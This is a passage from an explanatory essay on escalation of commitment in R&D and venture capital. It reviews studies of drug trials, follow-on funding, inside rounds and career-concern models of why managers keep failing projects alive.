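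Guedj and Scharfstein explain this by slightly changing the rule for when to continue a project. Suppose a Phase II trial costs 20 million dollars, success would be worth 100 million, and the company could not sell the drug if it stopped. The company should run the trial if the chance of success is at least 20%. Now suppose that if the company stopped, its managers would lose their jobs or their specialised knowledge would become useless, and that avoiding this is worth 5 million to them. They will run the trial at any chance above 15%. The company therefore runs trials it should not, on drugs with a 15% to 20% chance of success, so it starts more trials and a smaller share of them succeed.

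Executives at a mature company have less reason to run a trial that costs more than it is worth, because they choose among many drugs and can drop one without losing their jobs. Outside investors should refuse to pay for such a trial, so managers who want to run one need to have the cash already. The companies with more cash did have by far the worst record in Phase II.

Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge that the same pattern would appear if managers were too optimistic. Belief inertia could therefore produce it even if no manager put their job ahead of shareholders' interests.

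### Could the companies simply have had different drugs?

A company should accept a lower chance of success if the potential revenue is larger. If early-stage companies worked on more novel drugs or aimed at bigger markets, they could have been right to run more trials and fail more often. Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign of this. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, judged by how many earlier drugs worked in the same way, and controlling for novelty and market size barely changed the results. Drugs from early-stage companies also sold less, averaging $13 million in their first year on the market compared with $100 million for those from mature companies. This sales comparison is weak, however, because it covers only seven drugs from early-stage companies and 17 from mature ones, and because a large company can put more salespeople behind a drug.

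Small companies may also have started with worse drugs. That would explain their failures in Phase II, but if they could tell which drugs were bad, they should have stopped more of them after Phase I. They may not have been able to tell. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira found a similar but milder pattern across the industry and attributed it to experience in running trials. An inexperienced company that learns little from Phase I might send almost every drug on to Phase II, even if it is willing to stop projects. But inexperience does not readily explain why companies with more cash did so much worse than those with less.

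Some of the gap after Phase I might also arise because mature companies stop projects too readily. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects, emphasises that companies choose which compounds to test on commercial as well as technical grounds. A large company may drop a drug that works because the market looks too small.

Reluctance to stop projects remains the most convincing explanation for the results among companies with more cash, because it predicts both their eagerness to start Phase II and their poor results there. But the evidence for that group comes from 41 drugs, and the cash was not randomly assigned.

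### Delays that make companies hold on

Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, looked for events that increased how much a company had invested in a drug without changing the drug's prospects. Companies running trials file an expected completion date in a public register, so Guenzel and Liu could measure how late each phase finished. Their data cover more than 10,000 trial projects that US-based companies began between 1985 and 2019.

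Guenzel and Liu found that companies were less likely to end a project after a longer unexpected delay, even though such delays add to costs and use up time under patent. The average phase finished almost a year late. Companies ended 31% of projects at the next decision, and a delay one standard deviation longer lowered the chance of ending a project by about 4 percentage points.

Guenzel and Liu found no association between delays and expected sales, independent ratings of the drugs, or how much companies experimented with doses. This suggests that delays weren't a sign of improvements to the drug, such as a better dose. They also isolated delays that arose because hospitals and other trial sites had become busier since the trial began. These delays, which should be unrelated to the drug itself, had a similar effect.

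Guenzel and Liu provide the best field evidence that past investment itself can lead a firm to continue a research project. Their evidence is slightly weaker than a randomised experiment, because congestion at trial sites might affect a company's decision in ways other than delay. They tried to reduce this risk by repeating the analysis using only congestion caused by drugs for unrelated diseases, and the result held.

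Their explanation differs from Guedj and Scharfstein's. The effect did not depend on companies having no other drugs to turn to. It was about twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge throughout the phase, and also stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. The result for chief executives who stayed throughout resembles the effect of personal responsibility in the laboratory, though these decisions involved real drugs and large budgets.

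### Companies do respond to news from outside

Companies do sometimes act on evidence against their projects. In spring 2018, the drug company Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. The drug blocked an enzyme called IDO, and other companies were testing drugs that did the same. NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained by buying a company for $1.25 billion.

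Krieger (2021) recounts this episode in *Trials and Terminations* and tests whether such reactions are typical. He followed 10,639 Phase II projects between 1997 and 2014, counting a drug's use against each disease as a separate project. A rival's failure could be good news, because it leaves more of the market to the survivors, or bad news, because it suggests the approach doesn't work. To separate these effects, Krieger compared failures by rivals working on the same disease with failures by rivals whose drugs acted on the body in the same way.

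Krieger found that companies became 109% more likely to end their own project in the two quarters after the failure of a rival's drug that targeted the same disease through the same mechanism. The increase was 17% when the rival's drug shared only the mechanism. Failures of drugs that shared only the disease had no effect on average, although companies with few competitors became more likely to continue. Terminations did not rise before the rival's announcement, which makes it less likely that similar drugs were just failing at around the same time.

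These reactions are sensible, because companies responded most to the news that was most informative about their own drug. Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have run Phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, and that they redirected more than $2 billion. It is less clear whether they reacted enough. An average project had a 1.2% chance of ending in any quarter, so the great majority continued even after the most relevant kind of failure.

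Developers with projects already in Phase III did not respond at all to rivals' failures in Phase II. Krieger argues that they had better evidence of their own by then and could disregard a less advanced rival. That is reasonable, but people absorbed in finishing a project, as at Sony Ericsson, would behave the same way.

Companies also respond to changes in public funding for science. *Public Funding for Science and the Value of Corporate R&D Projects* (Huang and Jong, 2019) studied 570 projects in cell therapy, which uses living cells as treatments. In the early 2000s, the US government restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. American companies then started fewer cell therapy projects and discontinued more of their existing ones. They became more willing to invest again when the outlook for public funding recovered.

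Past spending on the projects was unchanged, but they would now be harder to complete, with less academic research to draw on and fewer willing partners. Leiden University (2019) quotes Jong as cautioning that it is always difficult to draw general conclusions from individual case studies. Still, the episode shows that companies will end research projects for reasons unrelated to how well the work is going. Some of those projects might have been worth keeping, because the funding outlook later improved.

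### Was stopping the better choice?

Company records are a good guide to who stops projects and a reasonably good guide to when, but the timing can be misleading because companies don't always announce that a project is over. Among the projects that Krieger could follow to an outcome or for eight years, companies officially ended 37% and moved 20% into Phase III. The other 43% were still listed in Phase II after eight years, many with no reported activity for long periods. Krieger calls these zombie projects. A company may have stopped paying for one years earlier without saying so, or may still be spending a little to keep it going.

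It is much harder to show that a company should have stopped. Even the worst figure in Guedj and Scharfstein's study, one success in 31 Phase II trials, is not enough to show it. At the average cost they cite, 31 trials would cost about 730 million dollars, so at that success rate a drug ready for Phase III would have to be worth at least that much to justify the spending. But one success in 31 is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 17%, at which the drug would need to be worth only about 140 million dollars. Whether the companies escalated depends on which success rate is closer to what they could have known, and on how much such a drug was worth at the time.

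Wrongly ended projects are even harder to detect. *Get fat fast*, a study of the stage-gate process, examines whether gates lead companies to throw out projects that could have succeeded. It focuses on projects whose size people usually underestimate at the start. At a gate, a company could easily penalise such a project for an early overrun, even when finishing it would still be worthwhile.

The answer may also depend on whose benefit counts. Guenzel and Liu found that holding on to delayed projects crowded out new ones, especially for other diseases. But among drugs for rare diseases that lack good treatments, delays made it more likely that a drug eventually reached patients. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, add that novel drug candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs, often from other developers.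 Ending a novel project may therefore be right for a company's shareholders even though other researchers lose what they would have learned from it.

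## Do venture capitalists keep funding companies that are failing?

Guedj and Scharfstein blamed weak drug trials on managers who had no other drug to develop. Venture capitalists do have other companies to fund. A venture capital firm raises a fund, mostly from outside investors called limited partners, and spreads it over perhaps 15 or 20 young companies. *Coordination Frictions in Venture Capital Syndicates* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) reports that the firm usually keeps 20% of the profits and writes off more than half of its investments. The firm's partners therefore have a financial reason to stop funding failing companies in time, and plenty of experience doing so.

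### The decision to invest again

A young company usually raises money in several rounds so that its investors can check its progress before investing more. At each round, a firm that already owns shares decides whether to make a follow-on investment.

Venture capital firms hold back part of each fund as reserves for further investment in companies they already back. In an example from Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, a $30 million fund has about $2 million for each of 15 companies. Its managers would like to start with $200,000 per company and keep the rest until they know more. But a founder may want at least $1 million at the start, which uses at least half of the company's allocation before the managers have learned much. The managers of a $300 million fund, with about $15 million for each company, can treat the same $1 million as a cheap trial and let the company fail if the first results are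 poor.

One or two people at a venture capital firm work closely with each company it funds, but an investment committee has to approve each payment, partly to guard against their attachment to the company, as Devigne, Manigart and Wright explain in *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making* (2016). The firm also depends on its co-investors. By the third round, the average start-up has nearly four backers, and usually none of them is able or willing to fund it alone.

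The investors must also agree on a new price. If they value a company at 8 million before the round and put in 2 million, the new shares make up 20% of it. A newcomer leading the round wants a low valuation, while the existing backers generally want a high one because their share of the company is about to shrink. In an inside round, only existing investors take part, so no outsider checks the price.

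### Stopping becomes rarer as the odds get worse

Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad*, asked whether American venture capital firms stop investing when they should. She interviewed people about how firms make these decisions and analysed US investments from 1989 to 2004. Because she could not observe what the partners knew about each company, she compared how the chances of success and of withdrawal changed over successive rounds. Success should become more likely and withdrawal rarer if the news about companies gets better, and firms should withdraw more often if it gets worse. Guler found that firms became less likely to withdraw as they took part in more rounds, even though expected returns were falling.

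In the laboratory experiments, each volunteer decided alone, so any error had to come from their own judgement. Guler concluded that individual bias explains only part of what venture capitalists do. Politics among a firm's partners can sway a decision regardless of the expected return. Co-investors can apply pressure through contracts that penalise a firm for dropping out. They and the limited partners also expect a good investor to stand by its companies in hard times, and a firm that doesn't may receive fewer invitations to later deals. In Guler's account, the committees and syndicates meant to protect a firm from one partner's enthusiasm also create these pressures.

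The main difficulty is that the rates of withdrawal and success could both fall without anyone escalating. Suppose investors fund 100 companies, half of which quickly show what they are worth. After one round, investors have dropped 30 of these and sold the other 20 at a profit. The remaining 50 develop slowly, and in the next round investors drop 5 and sell 5. The withdrawal rate has fallen from 30% to 10% and the success rate from 20% to 10%, although every decision may have been sensible. Researchers can control for industry and a company's age, but some slow companies will look just like fast ones in the data.

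The chance of success in the next round is also an imperfect guide to whether the next payment is worthwhile. Guler judged returns by how investments ended, because records of what each one earned were not available. A mature company may be less likely to succeed in any given round but need less money to finish. *Venture Capital and Sequential Investments* presents a model in which investors learn about a project, so it makes sense for them to start cautiously and invest faster as it matures. This could explain why investors become less likely to withdraw, but not why they should stay as the returns get worse.

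### Why some firms stop sooner than others

In her doctoral dissertation, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, Guler compared how many rounds of funding venture capital firms gave their companies between 1979 and 2001. She found that the firms differed significantly in how well they ended failing investments, but not in how they managed successful ones. Firms that were good at ending failing investments performed better in the long run, and those with more experience and fewer spare resources seemed to be better at it. Guler later reported the same contrast between successes and failures in *Pulling the Plug* (2018).

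Venture capitalists may keep funding failing companies because failure is harder to recognise than success. In *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), Guler followed US companies founded between 1989 and 1993 until 2004. Signs of progress such as patents predicted how venture capitalists invested in companies that later succeeded. These signs predicted little about investment in the other companies, where the investor's experience and distance from the company mattered more. It can be hard to tell, for instance, whether a start-up with rapidly growing sales but many departing customers has a bad product or just a bad manager. People who began optimistic can easily choose the more hopeful explanation, as participants did in Biyalogorsky and colleagues' experiment.

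Stopping early could be a result of a venture capital firm's success as well as a cause. A successful firm sees better new companies, so the best alternative use of its money (*A* in the continuation rule) is worth more and it *should* drop weak companies sooner. Choosing companies well also seems to matter a great deal. Jackson and Strebulaev's *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (2026) found that 5% of individual venture capitalists accounted for about 90% of net profits. Venture capitalists with five earlier successes were about 7 percentage points more likely to succeed with their next investment. Better access to promising companies may explain some of this, since investors who only just made a well-known annual ranking did better afterwards than those who narrowly missed it.

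### Local and foreign investors in Europe

Devigne and colleagues applied Guler's method to 684 technology companies in seven European countries. The companies received their first venture capital between 1994 and 2004, and the researchers followed them until 2011. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, they count 3,222 investment decisions: 2,399 by domestic investors, 568 by investors operating from another country, and 255 by the local branches of foreign firms.

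Across the whole sample, the chances of success and of withdrawal both fell over successive funding rounds, as they had in the United States. Devigne and colleagues concluded that domestic investors escalated more than cross-border investors, and that branch offices behaved more like the cross-border investors. They also looked at cases where one member of a syndicate quit and another stayed.

| Investor that stayed | How often it stayed when another quit | Investments that then ended badly |
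|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 1 in 4 | 50.2% |
| Cross-border | 1 in 4 | 36.1% |
| Foreign firm's local branch | 1 in 3 | 30.0% |

Domestic investors were thus no more likely to stay after a partner had left. They were more likely to regret it.

The statistical models show a similar pattern. Over successive rounds, the trend in withdrawals did not differ significantly between the groups, but the chance of success fell only for domestic investors. Devigne and colleagues read this as escalation, because investors whose prospects are getting worse should withdraw more often. But foreign investors may have owned better companies, which would also help to explain the lower failure rates in the table. They had more successes per termination than the sample as a whole. The results were similar when the researchers restricted the analysis to firms that had invested from a company's first round. This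 makes it less likely that foreign investors did well only because they arrived later, when companies were less risky, but it does not rule out that they chose better companies.

*Cross‐Border Investments and Venture Capital Exits in Europe* provides more direct support because it examines how and when investors end their investments. When foreign investors were involved, unsuccessful investments were more likely to end in a write-off or a sale of the shares back to the company's owners, and they ended sooner.

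Devigne and colleagues suggest that foreign investors find it easier to leave because they are less attached to the founder and have less to lose among local co-investors. A branch office is as close to the company as a domestic firm is, so they explain its behaviour differently, suggesting that executives from the foreign head office sit on the investment committee and take a more detached view. Adding more detached members to the committee is a plausible remedy for a funder to try, but the researchers had no information on who sat on each committee. Branches also belonged to more experienced firms, with a median of 78 earlier investments compared with 4 for domestic firms, although the main results held when the researchers controlled for this.

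### Following a company outside the fund's mandate

A fund normally tells its limited partners what kind of company it will back. An early-stage fund that invests in a mature company departs from this mandate, which the industry calls style drift. In the working paper *The Performance Puzzle in Venture Capital and Private Equity Style Drifts*, Cumming, Schwienbacher and Zhang (2024) studied style drift by US firms between 1980 and 2020.

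When a fund invested outside its mandate, the company was 2.2 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to reach a stock-market listing if this was the fund's first investment in it, but 1.5 to 1.7 points less likely if it was a follow-on investment. Cumming and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to escalation. They also cite Devigne and colleagues as having found more escalation in international investments, but that study found less.

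Selection could produce much the same pattern. An early-stage fund investing in a mature company for the first time can pick from the whole market, and presumably needs a strong reason to depart from its mandate. In a follow-on investment, the fund has already invested in the company, which may have outgrown the fund's expertise. Late-stage specialists may be eager to take over funding the companies that are doing well, which would make the original fund more likely to be asked for money by companies those specialists have turned down.

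Cumming and colleagues argue that a lack of relevant skills does not explain why funds do badly outside their mandates, because the funds' first investments outside them did well. But a fund could lack those skills and still do well if it made such investments only when it was unusually confident. The follow-on result also depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Without controls, 13.60% of follow-on investments outside the mandate led to a listing, compared with 14.08% of those within it. Cumming and colleagues report larger effects after accounting for how funds come to leave their mandates. Even so, a slightly lower chance of listing does not show whether the last payment was worth making.

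### When no new investor will pay

If existing backers escalate, this should be clearest in inside rounds, which include no new investors. *Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (Ewens, Rhodes-Kropf and Strebulaev, 2015) reports that companies were more likely to fail and less likely to go public after an inside round than after a round with new investors. Inside rounds also returned less per dollar invested. The paper considers escalation as a possible explanation, along with errors in measuring returns and companies having raised too little capital.

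Broughman and Fried (2012), in *Do VCs Use Inside Rounds to Dilute Founders*, investigated whether investors use inside rounds to take a bigger share of the company from its founders at an unfairly low price. They collected details of 50 Silicon Valley companies that were sold in 2003 or 2004. Almost every founder said that the existing investors had looked for outside money first and used an inside round only when they could not find it. Inside rounds were more common in companies that lost money for their investors, and when the stock market was falling. A broader random sample of US companies had similar patterns.

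Broughman and Fried also compared each company's valuation in its last round with the price it later sold for. Valuations were higher relative to the sale price in inside rounds, so the investors had generally overpaid rather than bought in at an unfairly low price. They may have done this to reduce the risk that founders would sue them. Of the 21 founders who had been through an inside round, three thought its terms were unfair, and one sued.

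Investors can have good reason to overpay for new shares in a weak company, because the money may also preserve the value of the shares they already own. Suppose investors own 40% of a company that will close unless it receives 2 million. With the money, it has a one-in-four chance of selling for 20 million, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. The investors put in the 2 million and receive new shares that make up 10% of the company. Those shares are worth only 0.5 million on average, but the investors' old shares, now diluted to 36% of the company, are worth another 1.8 million. The investors get 2.3 million of value for 2 million, so they were right to pay. If the chance of a sale were one in five, the total would be 1.84 million and they should have let the company close. The new shares are worth much less than 2 million in both cases, so low returns on inside rounds, in which existing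 investors provide the money, are not enough to show escalation.

Practitioners do often seem to get this wrong. In AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015), a venture investor recalls learning about sunk costs at business school, then having to relearn the lesson from experience. Most of the firm's follow-on investments to protect money already spent had turned out marginal or bad. The firm now tries to judge each investment by the return on the new money alone. This rule is useful, but in the example above it would wrongly reject the investment unless the investors also counted the new money's effect on their old shares.

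After its first few years, a fund typically stops backing new companies and keeps its remaining money for those it already owns. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite work by Ewens, Rhodes-Kropf and Strebulaev which found that funds past this point were more likely to keep financing poor performers. Under the continuation rule, this may be reasonable for the partners, because *A* now includes only their other existing companies. The limited partners, who could invest the money anywhere, would often do better to have it back. A budget that only current projects can use may therefore lead to wasteful continuation even when its managers choose well.

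Investors also use inside rounds to keep their stakes in their best companies. ION Analytics' *Venture backers re-up for late-stage rounds* reported in 2026 that existing investors were leading large rounds at rising valuations to preserve their ownership and board seats. Coatue, already an investor in the data company Databricks, led a round that valued it at $188 billion, up from $134 billion in February. Sequoia co-led a round for the legal technology company Harvey at $11 billion, the third Harvey round it had led.

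A round led by an existing investor can still include newcomers, so these deals may not all be inside rounds in the strict sense. The high valuations are also weak evidence of success when existing shareholders set them. But the companies were increasingly sought after, and their backers were competing to invest more. The venture investor Beyda points out in *Explaining Venture Capital* that outsiders struggle to tell from an inside round whether a company is doing well. A researcher who counted every such round as escalation would now misclassify some of the industry's most prized investments.

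### How co-investors complicate the choice

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe how investors in the same company can push each other towards either error. They draw largely on their experience with investors and founders, so their account is better evidence of how these problems arise than of how common they are.

Venture capitalists may keep funding a failing company because of a pay-to-play clause, a contract term that penalises investors who do not contribute their share of the next round. In a severe version, an investor who refuses loses its preferred shares, which carry special rights, and receives a tenth as many ordinary shares. Suppose an investor's existing stake is worth 1 million on average, and its share of the next round would cost 1 million and return 0.5 million. If the other investors are going ahead anyway, refusing would normally save it 0.5 million. Under the clause, refusing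 would also wipe out 0.9 million of its existing stake, so the investor contributes. Several investors could all contribute for this reason while privately thinking the company should close, unless enough of them agree to waive the clause.

The same clause can prevent wrongful termination. Existing investors know more about a company than outsiders do, so when one of them declines to invest again, outsiders suspect bad news. The real reason may be unrelated to the company, such as a change in priorities at a corporation that invests in start-ups. But potential investors cannot easily check this, and a viable company may go bankrupt because one backer left. The danger is greatest in a financial crisis, when new investors are scarce. In 2008 and 2009, venture capitalists were saving their cash for companies they had already funded, and even start-ups that had made good progress struggled to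 find new investors.

Investors can also disagree about when to stop because the same sale pays them differently depending on the size of their fund. Suppose a fund owns 40% of a company that has an $80 million offer, so selling would bring in $32 million. If the fund raised $30 million, the sale repays its limited partners in full, and the general partners begin to earn their share of profits. If it raised $300 million, the sale recovers only about a tenth of that. The general partners of the larger fund have more reason to refuse the offer and finance a gamble on a $300 million sale, even if the gamble is worth less than $80 million on average, because the limited partners would bear most of the loss.

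Some venture capital firms avoid sending a bad signal about a company by setting a rule in advance for whether they will invest in its later rounds. Founders Collective invests only in a company's first round, so outsiders learn nothing about the company when the firm doesn't invest again. Other early investors announce that they will join a later round only if another venture capital firm invests at least a set amount at a set valuation. This leaves the judgement to a firm with no earlier decision to defend, but a good company can lose its original backers' support just because no outside firm has offered to invest.

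## Why would a backer avoid admitting that a bet has failed?

Backers may continue a failing project to protect their reputations. A programme officer who closes a project she selected admits that the choice went wrong, and her employer may trust her with less money afterwards. If she continues, she protects her reputation for longer, but her employer pays for work that will probably fail. Economists use the term "career concerns" for people's interest in what their decisions reveal about their ability. Career concerns require an audience, unlike self-justification, which can also occur in private because people protect their opinion of themselves. They can lead backers to continue a project they know is bad.

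### A small model

Suppose half of all backers are skilled. A skilled backer picks a good project 80% of the time, and the others pick one 40% of the time. Each backer then learns privately whether the project is good. An observer, such as an employer or a donor, sees only whether the backer continues the project.

Out of 100 backers, 50 are able, and 10 of those have a bad project. Of the other 50, 30 have a bad project. If stopping a project reveals that it is bad, an observer learns that the backer is one of these 40, only 10 of whom are able. The observer's estimate of the probability that the backer is able therefore falls from 50% to 25%.

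The backer continues at a loss whenever the damage to his reputation from stopping matters more to him than his own share of the money wasted. Suppose continuing would leave the organisation 1 million worse off than stopping, and the backer would bear 1% of this, or 10,000, through a smaller bonus. Suppose also that each percentage point of the observer's belief is worth 1,000 to him in future pay. If no backer ever stops, the observer learns nothing from seeing one continue, and the belief stays at 50%. Stopping would lower it by 25 points, so the backer would lose 25,000 in future pay and save 10,000 of his bonus. He is therefore 15,000 better off if he continues, even though his organisation loses 1 million.

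A backer is more tempted to hide a failed bet when colleagues are honest about theirs. If everyone else with a bad project stops, observers assume that anyone who continues has a good one.

| Observer's belief that the backer is able | Nobody with a bad project stops | Everybody with a bad project stops |
|---|---|---|
| After the backer continues | 50% | 67% |
| After the backer stops | 25% | 25% |
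| Reputation lost by stopping | 25 points | 42 points |

In this example, backers always stop bad projects if continuing would cost them personally more than about 42,000, and never do if it would cost them less than 25,000. Between those amounts, some stop and some don't. At 31,250, the incentives balance when half the backers stop.

A project's failure doesn't prove that it was a bad bet, because good projects fail too, especially in research. Suppose that good projects succeed half the time and bad ones 10% of the time, and that nobody stops early. If a backer continues and the project fails, the observer's belief is 44%, compared with 25% if the backer stops. Failure at the end could be bad luck, whereas in this model only a backer with a bad project would stop early.

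This argument depends heavily on that last assumption. If able backers also often had to stop, because nobody can reliably pick winners in their field, stopping would be much weaker evidence about a backer's ability, and backers would have less reason to avoid it.

### Private information and unsettled reputations

Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, proved a more general version of this result. In their model, a manager chooses between two projects, only one of which will suit future conditions. Talented managers are more likely to foresee which one. A manager who cannot foresee this picks at random and learns partway through whether the choice was right. If it was wrong, switching to the other project would still earn more than it costs. But only a manager who lacked foresight would need to switch, so switching lowers the manager's standing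 with future employers.

Kanodia and colleagues found the same three outcomes as in the small model. Managers always, sometimes or never switch when they should, depending on how the gain from switching compares with the damage to their future wages. The manager in their model is self-employed and bears the entire loss from continuing, so someone who spends other people's money would need much less encouragement to continue.

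In the model, the problem disappears if observers can see what the manager sees, because they already know about the mistake and switching does him no further harm. The manager also switches if talent makes little difference to pay, or if observers have already made up their minds about his ability. In the small model, suppose the observer is initially 97% sure that a backer is able. Stopping lowers this to about 92%, and continuing could raise it to 98.5% at most. The difference is worth 7,000 to the backer, less than the 10,000 he would lose by continuing, so he stops. A backer with a hopeless reputation has just as little to protect. On this account, escalation should be worst among people whose ability is still in doubt.

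Kanodia and colleagues sketch an extension in which managers' behavior would look exactly like a sunk cost effect. If talented managers tend to discover problems early, a late reversal damages a manager's reputation more than an early one. Managers would then abandon projects when little had been spent and hold on when a lot had, even if they didn't care about the past spending itself. This could also explain Guenzel and Liu's finding that companies held on to delayed drug projects, particularly when the same chief executive had been in charge throughout.

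The theory is hard to test with company records, because a manager who is hiding bad news will not leave proof of it. Kanodia and colleagues expected documented cases to come only from people whose reputations were protected, for example by anonymity or the passage of time. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controls who knows what. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports experiments in which a difference in information between the parties played a key role in when people escalated. This supports the mechanism, but it cannot be the only one, because most of the volunteers who wanted to finish the radar-proof plane in Arkes and Blumer's study had no career at stake.

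Boot (1992), in *Why Hang on to Losers?*, applied similar reasoning to divestitures, in which a company sells off part of its business. Everyone can see whether managers sell a unit, but only the managers learn early how the investments they started will turn out. Boot showed that they sell too little, which gives an outsider an opportunity to buy the whole company and sell the unit its managers were too embarrassed to sell. Even in theory, the threat of such a takeover only partly corrects the problem, because Boot found it credible only for companies whose assets are moderately specialised. A foundation or a science ministry faces no such threat, because nobody can buy it to close its failed programmes.

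### Newcomers who overreact and veterans who don't react enough

A backer may want to look like a fast learner as well as someone who chooses well. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) considered a manager who wants to look like a fast learner and adjusts an investment repeatedly. The manager at first exaggerates his own information and later becomes too conservative, refusing to change course when new information arrives.

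People with good information can act on it boldly, so a new manager with mediocre information gains by making large changes, which make him look well informed. Once he has made several decisions, a large change suggests that his earlier information was poor, so he makes small changes or none. A new programme officer might close a project after one weak report, and ten years later keep funding a similar project after five. Both decisions could be wrong, and both would come from the same wish to look well informed.

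*Young CEOs Going All In*, an article in the business magazine strategy+business, similarly suggests that older chief executives may be cautious because they fear a sudden shift will make their past decisions look faulty. It also mentions that they may be too financially secure to bother. But if able people improve their information faster than others do, observers could take a well-timed reversal as a sign of ability. Backers would then have a reason to stop bad projects, and might stop a few good ones too.

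Expectations about the project also matter. Halac and Kremer, in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, modelled managers who learn privately about a project through bad news, such as a loan default. Distortions in the managers' decisions tended to grow with the project's expected quality, which suggests that managers may be more inclined to hide bad ventures in good times. The results differ when managers learn from good news. Research often works that way, with little news until a breakthrough, so the conclusion about bank lending may not apply to science.

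### Waiting to fail in company

A backer who must eventually stop funding a failed bet can still choose when to stop. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev (2013), in *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, showed why a backer may benefit from waiting until others are stopping too.

In one model, each project either pays off at some unpredictable time or never does. Running it costs money, and the longer it goes without a payoff, the less likely it is to produce one. Only the manager knows how large the payoff would be. Managers with better projects rightly persist for longer, so observers take quitting early as a sign of a poor project and a less able manager. Everyone therefore waits too long to quit, because managers with the worst projects want theirs to look better, and managers with better projects wait even longer to distinguish themselves.

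Then an event hits the whole industry and forces a random share of projects to close, including some run by able people. Outsiders cannot tell who had to close and who chose to. Stopping therefore damages a reputation less for a short time, and people with weak projects take the opportunity to stop. With Grenadier and colleagues' parameter values, an event that forces 1% of projects to close leads to the closure of 10%. When the event hits 5% of projects, 17.5% of the unaffected ones close as well.

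The small model gives a similar result. At a personal cost of 10,000, no backer would normally stop a bad project. If an outside event forced one backer in ten to stop, whatever the quality of the project, about one in seven of the unaffected backers with bad projects would stop too.

The prospect of such a shock makes people hold on longer. Grenadier and colleagues use the term "living dead" for projects that survive only because their managers are protecting a reputation. In their numerical example, every project still running after about five years without a payoff belongs to this group. The example illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of how many such projects exist. The model also implies that an occasional shock can be useful, because it ends projects that would otherwise continue for years.

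The event need not be bad for the whole industry. Grenadier and colleagues give the example of polysilicon, the main raw material in many solar panels, whose price fell from a peak of $475 a kilogram in 2008 to less than $40 in 2011. The drop helped manufacturers that used a lot of polysilicon but drove out others, such as Solyndra, that had bet on different materials. Outsiders could not easily tell which of the failed firms would have survived at the old price. Grenadier and colleagues also cite Rajan's account of banks in New England, which seem to have under-reported their loan losses for much of 1988 and 1989 and then declared them together when bad news arrived.

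This complicates the earlier evidence from drug companies. Krieger found that companies were much more likely to end a project after a rival's similar drug had failed, and interpreted this as sensible learning. But a rival's failure also gives managers an excuse to end projects they had long doubted. The excuse is strongest when the two drugs are most alike, which is also when the rival's failure is most informative, so both explanations predict the strong reaction Krieger observed.

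### The cost of making managers report bad news

If managers hide bad news because it would hurt them, an employer could pay them to reveal it. Simester and Zhang (2010), in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?*, explain why companies may choose not to. A company that rewards success encourages managers to go ahead even when they know demand will be low. To prevent this, it must also reward them for ending products, but that reward weakens their incentive to create a successful product.

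Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 100,000 for a successful product and usually nothing for one with low demand. The company then offers 30,000 for ending a product with low demand. The manager now gains only 70,000 more from a success than from ending a product early, and may work less hard to succeed. To restore the difference, the company has to raise the success bonus to 130,000, which makes both good and bad products more expensive. According to Simester and Zhang, a company must therefore either pay more for success or accept that it will keep investing in some bad products.

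A company that chooses the second option tolerates escalation because preventing it would cost more. An outsider would be right that each bad product should have been stopped, but the company might have no cheaper way to run its product development.

### What happens when the decision-maker changes

Career concerns only matter if failure damages careers, as it seems to in banking. Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017), in *Credit and Punishment*, followed nearly 1,500 corporate bankers between 1994 and 2014 and found that bankers were more likely to leave their bank after a borrower in their portfolio defaulted, went bankrupt or was downgraded. This only partly supports the models, because it shows that bad outcomes hurt careers, not that admitting a mistake early hurts them more than letting it run.

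Personnel changes provide a more direct test of whether career concerns keep bad projects alive. If career concerns do this, bad projects should end soon after the person responsible leaves, because a successor did not make the original bet and can abandon it without damaging their own reputation.

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, tested this idea by studying how banks recognized and wrote off problem loans. They concluded that turnover among senior managers led banks to reduce their commitment to such loans. However, the losses may have caused the turnover. A bank whose loans are going bad is likely to replace its executives and to write off the loans, even if the old executives would also have written them off.

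Retirements help to separate these possibilities, since people usually retire because of their age. Weisbach, in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions* (1995), studied 271 large acquisitions completed between 1971 and 1982, of which the buyers had sold 43.9% by the end of 1989. Companies were more likely to sell an acquisition at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable, around the time they changed chief executive. The effect was similar whether the old chief executive had resigned or retired normally. It is therefore unlikely that companies were simply dismissing chief executives and selling bad acquisitions in response to the same poor results.

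*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, 2018) uses retirement even more strictly, examining only chief executives of Indian banks who were replaced because they had reached retirement age. Their successors set aside more money for future bad loans and reduced lending, and the banks' share prices then fell. The study found that evergreening, the practice of lending more to troubled borrowers so that their old loans do not default, could not explain these results, even though they look like new managers exposing what the old ones had hidden. It instead emphasises that a bank's risks are hard to see and can change quickly, so a newcomer who knows less about them has reason to be careful. If so, some of the loans that a newcomer treats as doubtful may be sound.

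Newcomers also have career concerns. A new chief executive who declares large losses at once can blame the predecessor and will find it easier to show improvement the following year. In Prendergast and Stole's model, new managers may also overreact to look well informed. A burst of terminations after a new appointment could therefore mean that the predecessor held on to projects too long, that the successor ended them too soon, or both.

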